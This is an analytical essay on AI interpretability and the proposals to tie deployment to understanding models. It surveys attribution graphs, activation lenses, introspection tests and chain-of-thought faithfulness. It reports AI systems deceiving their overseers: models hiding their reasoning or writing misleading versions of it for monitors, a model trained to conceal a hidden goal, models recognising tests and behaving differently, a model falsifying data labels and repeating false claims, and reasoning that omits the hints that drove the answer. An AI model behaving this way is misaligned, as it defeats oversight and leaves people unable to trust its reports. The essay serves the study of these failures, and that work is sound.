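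Amodei was especially concerned about deception. He argued that training might produce models that deceive people and seek power, and that researchers could not catch a model thinking about doing either. Good behaviour is weak evidence against this danger, because a deceptive model would also behave well while people were watching.

Gülen (2025) reports in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* that Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. This is a more modest aim than the MRI. An activation probe that flags deception would count towards it. Detecting most problems could also leave serious ones undetected. If a model has ten independent problems and the tools have a 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

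In September 2026 Amodei wrote that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports. Anthropic might meet its target anyway, because detecting a problem takes less knowledge than explaining it. But success would be hard to confirm, because to show that its tools find most problems, a company needs to estimate how many there are, including those it has missed.

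A partial understanding can also make people too confident. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a blog post responding to the essay, disputes the view that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Its author once held that view, and acknowledges that Amodei made a weaker claim than the one the post disputes.

Invented numbers show how the harm could arise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden flaw and a scan finds 60 of them. Of the 940 models that pass, 40 are still dangerous, so a clean scan makes a flaw less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose also that the developers' monitoring would catch 80% of such flaws, but they relax it after a clean scan and catch only 50%. They then miss 20 of the remaining 40. The stricter monitoring without a scan would also have missed 20 of the original 100, so the scan has made the developers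 no safer.

This is a reason to keep monitoring after a clean scan, but hardly a reason to skip the scan. If the developers had left their monitoring unchanged, they would have missed only 8 flaws.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also argued that companies across the field should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, because models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception. He thinks today's models provide much more evidence about how such systems fail. An extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls "critical levels" could therefore reduce the risk substantially, if developers spend it on interpretability, alignment, security and testing.

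Defenders of iterative deployment are right that some understanding has to come after building, because researchers could not have studied the failures of 2026's agents on the models of 2023. But that understanding doesn't have to come after release, since a developer can study a model in a sandbox.

### A limit based on prediction

Pachocki's post went further than Amodei's target by making permission to continue depend on progress in understanding. He proposed that developers commit to common limits on their models and not cross them "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone", as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes him. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He expects current alignment auditing methods to get worse and models to become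 more aware that they are being tested, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. He also thinks AI could help produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, probably faster than it can help with monitoring.

The limits would rest partly on log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer takes text that the model has not seen in training and splits it into N tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next: p₁ to the first, p₂ to the second, and so on. Its log-perplexity is

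L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower value means better predictions, and e⁻ᴸ gives a kind of average probability for the correct token. The percentages below are Pachocki's published values converted this way, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
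| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A more recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Further new abilities, not yet known |

These small steps compound. Over a 100-token passage, the model at 0.76 gives the actual text about three million (e¹⁵) times the probability that GPT-4 does.

Pachocki prefers this measure because new abilities have appeared as it fell, while ordinary benchmarks soon become too easy. But he admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. This is a good reason to be careful with the next model. It is also a poor basis for choosing a limit, because a limit of 0.70 might come long before a dangerous ability appears, just before it, or after it.

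He also acknowledges four weaknesses listed in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers use different data, the score does not correspond to any useful task, chain-of-thought reasoning makes models more capable without improving the score, and nobody knows how low the score can go. The third weakness is the most serious for a limit based on the score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

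The measurements are uncertain as well. They come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat them, and the company says it has little held-out data. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues mathematically that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is. Mowshowitz still wants every developer to publish its scores, because even if outsiders couldn't compare them between companies, they could see how fast each company is progressing.

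Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He wants the industry to settle these details in a common standard.

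Requiring understanding before deployment is difficult because there is no agreed test of whether researchers understand a model. They might be tested on whether they can explain outputs that an examiner picks at random, predict what the model will do in new situations, or find flaws that somebody has deliberately planted. A research team could pass one of these tests and fail the others, and developers could choose whichever test their newest model happens to pass. A regulator could limit this by fixing the test and the pass mark beforehand, as the FDA does when it approves a plan for changing a medical device.

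Pachocki's own example is less demanding than any of these tests. Developers could reach his milestone with a better monitor, even if researchers still could not explain a single output. His proposal therefore resembles a staged release that starts earlier, during development, and in which no company decides alone whether to move to the next stage.

### Models that stay inside the company

Two days after Pachocki's post, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Her Axios article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who told her that these models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors.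 Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Readers cannot check who the two dozen sources are or what they have seen. Their accounts are enough to show that there is a debate, but not what share of the staff has doubts, and worried employees have more reason than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. The claim that stronger models are harder to monitor has better support, because OpenAI has said the same publicly.

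Some people want companies to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. The companies would then still be using the models before understanding them, and fewer outsiders could see what the models do. Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which was not a customer testing a new product. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

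If understanding has to come before use, a rule about public release applies too late. It would have to apply before employees start working with the model, and perhaps before training.

### The statements of 30 November

Amodei proposed rules of this kind on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". It also depends on how carefully developers train the model and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but wants developers to slow down.

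Amodei asks for a law that would make companies assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes two further proposals. Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards do not match its capabilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from repeatedly improving their successors without human involvement.

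Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of this wait. In the meantime, its staff may use the new model for safety and security research once they have confirmed that it is safe enough for internal use. The wait gives researchers time to study the model but doesn't guarantee that they will understand it. If they have found nothing alarming after 14 days, the company can proceed, whether the model is harmless or they failed to understand it. Pachocki's milestone would require a result, which is more demanding but also harder to define.

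Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that smaller internal research continues. Amodei said the company would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by January.

A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes the shared thresholds. They also want evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. They argue that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Altman wrote in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, that monitorability and alignment will limit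 progress for now, but that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

This is a different reason for understanding a model from Rudin's. She wants people to understand a model so that they can find its mistakes, while Altman and Brockman think people could lose control even of a model that is trying to do what they want. If they are right, a model's clean record would not be enough to justify deploying it. But they do not say how well people must understand a system to control it, and people control many things they understand poorly.

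Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the two companies differ mainly over who decides. OpenAI proposes an agreement between developers, and Amodei wants a law. Neither proposes stopping development.

### What waiting costs

Amodei thinks waiting has drawbacks. In his September essay he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, some patients will die because a model came a year late. But the harm depends on what is delayed. If Anthropic postpones pretraining, people keep the models they have and wait longer for a better one. A bank that postpones an opaque loan model can keep using its officers and scorecards, so following Rudin's advice does little harm there.

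Competitors may also refuse to wait. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose its lead after two such delays if its rivals kept going. OpenAI says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

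Governments have not promised to help. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

Amodei partly accepts the argument from competition, since he opposes a pause that might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this objection is fairly weak because the American lead is large. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if everyone took part. He also finds no explanation in Amodei's essay for the belief that developers can build AI safely, or that Anthropic would notice if they could not. Competition is a reason to seek a common rule, and it may make waiting alone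 pointless, but it doesn't make the model safer to use.

### Four questions of fact

People who agreed on all the evidence could still disagree about how to weigh a cure that comes late against a risk to people who never chose to use AI. But much of the dispute depends on four factual questions:

- How much can researchers explain about why a model produced a particular output? If they can explain very little, requiring an explanation before deployment amounts to a ban.
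- Can people trust a model's written reasoning as an explanation? If they can, developers may already have much of the understanding that critics ask for.
- Does monitoring catch the failures that tests miss, including those that no user would notice?
- Does releasing a model in stages change what a company decides, or does the company go ahead whatever it finds?

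## How much interpretability explains about a single output

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines one short answer in unusual detail. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model added "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data, and the answer would be "Austin" in both cases.

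Explaining why a model answered "Austin" is much easier than explaining why it advised a bank to turn down a particular loan applicant. The prompt has nine words, the answer has one, and it is clear what a sensible explanation would look like. A method that fails on this case is unlikely to explain the loan advice.

An explanation of an output should be causal, complete and predictive. It is causal if changing one of the factors in it changes the output, complete if it leaves out little of what produced the output, and predictive if someone who knows it can work out what the model will do with new inputs. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms, and cite recent work arguing that such claims should be falsifiable and reproducible. Being predictive does the most to make an explanation falsifiable, because a prediction can turn out wrong.

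Researchers have four main ways to investigate an answer like this one:

| Method | Question | What it could reveal about "Austin" | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Which words mattered? | "Dallas" and "capital" probably mattered most | How the model combined them |
| Training-data attribution | Which training examples mattered? | Texts about Texas, or a very similar sentence | What the model computed on this occasion |
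| Attribution graph | Which internal steps mattered? | A path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and a shortcut | Whatever the readable replacement fails to copy, and why information moved between words |
| Putting activations into words | Which concepts was the model ready to express? | Possibly "Texas", before the answer appears | Concepts that need more than one token, and processing that never takes the form of words |

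### Words and training examples

To find out which words mattered, a researcher can delete each one in turn and measure how far the probability of the output falls. A quicker method uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the numbers representing a word would change the output:

score = x · ∂y/∂x

Here x stands for the numbers that represent the word, and y for the strength of the output. Neither method would show whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin".

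These scores measure real effects, but they can mislead when factors overlap. Suppose a loan file mentions the same missed payment twice, and the model advises refusal with a probability of 90% if the file contains one or both mentions and 30% if it contains neither. Deleting one mention at a time gives each a score of zero, although together they account for 60 percentage points. SHAP, which averages over the different orders in which one could delete them, gives each mention 30 points. Both calculations are correct, but if an applicant had only one mention removed because of its SHAP score, the probability would still be 90%.

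Training-data attribution goes further back and looks for the examples that led the model to answer as it does. Ideally, a developer would remove one example, train the model again with everything else the same, and compare the two versions:

influence = ln p(output, trained with the example) − ln p(output, trained without it)

Nobody can retrain a large model for every document in its training data, so researchers use other methods to trace an output to that data. The methods Barez and colleagues survey include searching the training data for passages that match the output word for word, using gradients to estimate how the weights would respond to a change in the data, and inferring influence from models retrained on different parts of the data.

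Finding "the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin" in the training data would make memorisation more plausible but would not prove it, because the model could have read the sentence and still work out the answer in two steps. For a loan refusal, the influence may be spread over thousands of texts that each have very little effect. This kind of analysis is of little use to the bank, which usually has no access to the training data, but is more useful to a developer who suspects that the model learned to refuse loans from a batch of biased decisions and wants to find that batch.

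### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph can show intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Anthropic used for the Dallas prompt. The method uses a more readable replacement for the parts of the model that transform the information at each word.

1. They train a second network to reproduce what these parts do, using features that people can often recognise as concepts.
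2. They run the prompt and record which features are active. Wherever the replacement differs from the original, they add an error node containing the difference. They keep attention, which moves information between words, exactly as it was in the original model.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the final word.
4. They prune the graph by dropping features and links that have little effect on the answer.
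5. They read texts that activate each remaining feature, give it a label, and group features that play similar roles.
6. They suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In the first step, the replacement should copy the original closely but use few features at a time. Training therefore minimises

copying error + λ · (penalty for active features)

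A higher λ makes the replacement easier to read but less accurate. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token.

The third step is simple arithmetic. If a feature has activity a and its connection to a later feature has strength w, its influence on that feature is a · w. The later feature adds up everything it receives,

h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

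and becomes active if h exceeds a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" has a threshold of 5. It receives 4 from "Texas" features, 3 from features that promote capitals, and 1 from an error node. The total is 8, so the feature is active. Without the "Texas" features the total would be 4, and it would be inactive. An eighth of its input comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

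### From Dallas to Austin

In the real graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". "Dallas" also links directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues had to test it on the original. They chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which gave them a set of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas"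 features and activated the "California" features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence for the two-step route, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to name the capital of California. But the experiment doesn't show how much the two-step route contributed to the original answer. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity, which is more drastic than switching them off.

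In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a group of neurons associated with Dallas and Texas to zero in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with published weights. The probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, while that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, so other parts of the model must have supported it too.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have replicated and extended this work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents an open library for building such graphs, which its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion weights. Using the library requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't directly check Anthropic's findings on Claude.

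### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even there they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If a bank promised this kind of explanation to every applicant it refused, it probably couldn't provide one to most of them.

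The replacement accounts for part of the shortfall. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement for an 18-layer test model on its own, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was demanding because it excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident. The normalised copying error was about 11.5% for the test model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Error nodes make the replacement's output match the original's exactly on the prompt under study, but only by adding back whatever the replacement missed.

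Pruning also lowers the share of behaviour explained, typically by about 20%, while cutting the number of nodes to about a tenth. A completeness score measures how far readable features account for the most important steps. For one prompt that called for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes, few enough to take in at a glance, scored 0.58.

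Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows which information moved between words but not why. When the test model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have very little influence. The researchers suspect that it mattered mainly through attention, where their method could not detect it. In a long loan file, which information the model uses and which it ignores may matter most. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since developed a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and to include them in the graphs.

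Long prompts and outputs are harder to explain. Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of links before pruning, and the number grows with the prompt's length. Each graph also explains only one output token. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that fully labelling one graph by hand takes one to two researcher-hours. At that rate, explaining every token of a 200-token recommendation would take 200 to 400 researcher-hours. A researcher could examine only the decisive tokens, such as the word "refuse", but would first have to identify them. If the model wrote out its reasoning, the decisive tokens may be in that reasoning, many tokens before the recommendation.

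A graph can also describe a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another with the effects of switching features off in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they made the same change in the prompt-specific replacement model and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

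### Influence and computation

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. One of its headings reads, "Explanations of attribution graphs are not explanations of computational graphs." A replacement model is made of simpler functions than the model it imitates, so it is hard to relate an explanation of the replacement to the original model's weights.

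A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose part of a model multiplies two numbers, x and y. On one input x is 2 and y is 3, so the result is 6. Near this input, each extra unit of x adds 3 to the result and each extra unit of y adds 2. A researcher who knows only these influences would predict that doubling both numbers gives

6 + (2 · 3) + (3 · 2) = 18

The model computes 4 · 6 = 24. The influences are correct for the original input, but they don't show that the rule is multiplication. Ameisen and colleagues similarly compare their prompt-specific replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it further away.

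Bushnaq and colleagues instead split the model's weights into small components that add up to the originals. They train the components so that only a few matter for any given input, and check that the others are unnecessary by removing them in combinations chosen to damage the output as much as possible. They understood some of the components well enough to rewrite by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

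Predictably editing a mechanism is stronger evidence of understanding it than drawing it. But their model had only 67 million weights in four layers, and the Bank of England experiment used Gemma 3 12B, which has about 180 times as many weights. They also draw attribution graphs between their components, and their warning presumably applies to those graphs too.

### Letting models label the graphs

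Researchers can save much of the labelling time by using another language model. Patel and colleagues built graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and had GPT-5 mini describe each feature. GPT-5 mini then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the rest in batches, and merged or dropped groups that added nothing. This cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a fuller one.

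They tried it on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about American states and half about countries. The system found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. In two others the step was in the graph but the system missed it, and in the last the step was not in the graph. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the groups influenced the answers.

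The team also compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Another model read a description of a group and tried to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size, compared with 10% for guessing. On a similar test with text samples, where guessing would give 50%, the two were nearly equal at 81.8% and 81.7%.

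These scores measure only whether a group is coherent and recognisable, so a group can score well and still miss the mechanism the model used. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to reveal the structure that earlier work had found.

Arora and colleagues' system also labels its groups automatically. They scored each label by how well another model could use it to predict a group's behaviour. For the inputs that activate a group, predictions from a human expert's labels had an average correlation of 0.779 with the real behaviour, and those from the automatic labels 0.774. For a group's effect on the output, the figures were 0.648 for the expert's labels and 0.812 for the automatic ones. The comparison covers only eight groups, and it favours the automatic labels because the researchers kept the best of 20 for each group.

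One of their groups shows how a label can mislead. They studied a prompt that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. Switching off a group automatically labeled "urgent medication reminders" stopped the dangerous answers altogether. On closer inspection, the researchers thought the group was probably involved in following instructions generally. A developer who trusted the label might believe it had found the cause of one failure, when it had probably weakened the model's general ability to follow instructions.

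Automatic labelling may be most useful for choosing what people should review. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a stronger model rate how interesting they were. People then reviewed ten and found two that deserved attention. In one, features for rivers were active before the text mentioned water, and the model went on to name a river.

### Turning activations into words

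Another approach does without a graph and translates a model's activations into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. The researchers take 1,000 texts and measure how small changes in the activations at each layer affect the words that the model produces then or later. They average these effects over all the texts, which gives a direction v for every token the model can produce. For new activations h, each token's score is roughly

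score = v · h

The highest-scoring words are those the model is ready to use, even if it never uses them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the brain activity that people can describe, as opposed to the activity that adjusts their posture.

The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In its middle layers, the list included "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". They tried similar swaps on 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step. The new answer ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These models are much more recent than the one in the Dallas study.

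The method can also show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, followed in later layers by 42 and then 49.

However, a word can be on the list without affecting the output. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared on the list whatever the task was. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model changed its answer about which language the passage was in, and the famous author it named changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

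The lens can also miss information that the model uses. The model could continue a text with lines of roughly the right length, which requires some record of how long each line is, but no numbers appeared on the list until the researchers asked about the length. The part of the activations that the lens can translate into words never accounted for more than 10% of their variation, and the basic method covers only concepts that fit into a single token.

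Barez and colleagues urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. If the name of a religion appeared on the list while a model assessed a loan applicant, that would suggest the model had registered her religion, but not that it counted against her. To check whether it did, the bank would have to swap the word for another and see whether the advice changed, and even that would test only one route by which religion might matter. Her religion could also have affected the advice without appearing on the list. The Bank of England researchers faced the same problem, since finding information about race in Gemma's activations did not by itself explain a refusal.

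### Predicting what the model will do next

An explanation that fits one output may fail on the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, some of which estimate the size of the sum while another computes the last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98, as one might expect if it had used 9 + 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise against reading too much into such numbers. The general account of parallel paths held up, but it wasn't precise enough to predict the last digit both times.

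A mechanism may also be present for one prompt and absent for a similar one. Lindsey and colleagues found that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, it often has candidates for the last word before it begins the second line. When they made "rabbit" a less likely ending, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. But they found signs of this planning in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed it in the others, or the model may not always plan.

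A bank could test an attribution graph on altered applications, just as it could test a model's stated rule. Suppose an explanation based on the graph correctly predicts the model's advice on 90 of 100 applications. If a simple rule, inferred from repeated runs without looking inside the model, gets 88 right, the graph has added very little. The Dallas prompt is a poor guide to how such a comparison would turn out, because anyone who knows American geography can predict the answers without a graph.

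### Looking for hidden goals before a release

Before a major release, developers often audit a model and publish the results in a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Auditors need less from internal analysis than a refused applicant who wants to know the reasons for the decision, because they only have to find out whether something is wrong with the model, and a single revealing feature may be enough to show that.

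Lindsey and colleagues tried this on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal concerning reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on texts about a fictional study that had found biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to give answers that satisfied some of these biases, and penalised it for mentioning the biases. When people asked about its motives, it did not disclose them.

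In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only in passages about the fictional study or its biases. The researchers gave the model 100 short questions and statements, formatted as a conversation between a person and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100, whatever the subject. Without that formatting, it was active in only one. The model seemed to have associated the biases with the assistant role.

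The features also affected what the model wrote. After listing good law schools, it mentioned calling 911, the American emergency number, in 42% of 50 samples and encouraged the user to vote in another 56%. Both behaviours matched biases described in the fictional study, but the model had practised only the voting one in training. When the researchers suppressed the features related to the biases, mentions of 911 fell to 6% and encouragement to vote fell to 0%.

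In another case, the model output "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The bias features had only a weak influence on this answer, and several other paths contributed more. Training seemed to have given the model a separate tendency to mention chocolate whenever the subject was food. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but a developer who looked only at those features would have missed most of the mechanism.

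This result shows that internal analysis can expose a goal that a model's answers don't reveal. It is weak evidence of how often that would happen in a real audit. The researchers knew a goal was there, and the texts about the fictional study made its main feature easy to recognise. A goal that arose by accident would not come with documents describing it. Lindsey and colleagues see a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety.

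In similar audits, the Jacobian lens found the words "secretly" and "trick" in the activations of a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. In tests of how models behave when they have an opportunity to do harm, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the activations, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these words from the activations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that the test had not revealed.

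A developer could not have learned this by reading the model's answers, because the answers looked safe. A developer that discovers this before release has reason to distrust its other test results and to design more realistic tests. It should also check that removing unrelated words doesn't produce the same behaviour, since any change to the activations might disturb the model. Even if it doesn't, the developer still has to find out how often the model would behave this way in real use.

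## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

Examining a model's activations requires access to its weights and hours of skilled work, but its chain of thought is already in plain language. Before the bank's model advises refusing a loan, it might write that the applicant's debt repayments take 45% of her income, that this is too much, and that her short time in her job adds to the risk. This reasoning may not describe how the model reached its advice, even though it reads like an explanation.

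### How the text relates to the computation

A model writes its chain of thought the same way it writes its answer, one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The chain of thought can therefore affect the answer. For example, once the model has written "45%", it can use that figure in later steps.

But the text carries only a small part of what the model computes. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17, bits of information, while the model computes thousands of activations at every layer to choose it. Later tokens can also draw on those activations directly through attention, so information about the applicant can affect the advice without appearing in the text.

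Training doesn't ensure that a model's written reasoning accurately describes how it reached its answer. A model first learns to predict what people have written, including their explanations of their own decisions, so it learns what a sensible reason for refusing a loan looks like. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for successful answers, which makes reasoning that leads to those answers more common, whether or not it describes the model's computation correctly.

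### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found parallel paths, one of which computes the last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That explanation did not match the computation they had traced. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but developed its own way of adding during training.

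The reply is still a correct proof that the answer is 95, so someone who only wants to check the sum can use it. But a refused loan applicant needs to know which method the model used to reach its decision.

Claude explained its method after giving the sum, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, so if Claude had written out the carrying first, it might well have used it. The example therefore shows that a model's account of its method can be wrong, as people can be about why they chose a pair of stockings, but it is weak evidence about chains of thought.

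### Asking models about their internal states

Researchers have also tested whether models can report on their own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. He knew which concept he had added, so he could check the model's answer. At the most favourable setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

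A model that succeeds a fifth of the time has some access to its own state, but its denials are worth little. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that the applicant's religion is active in the model's activations, and asks the model. If the model reports this 20% of the time when it is true and never when it is false, a denial lowers the chance only to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

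Anthropic's experiment with the Spanish passage showed that a model's reports and its behaviour can also depend on different activations. Barez and colleagues treat models' interpretations of themselves as a research method that needs its own validation procedures.

A model may also report falsely on what it has done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by Apollo Research in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. Such false reports could come from poor self-knowledge or from dishonesty, and a reader can't tell which from the reply alone.

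### Experiments with hints

To test a chain of thought, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, and the simplest way is to supply it themselves. In April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answer, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. They looked at the cases in which the hint changed the answer and calculated

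faithfulness = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all changed answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and did not mention using the hints.

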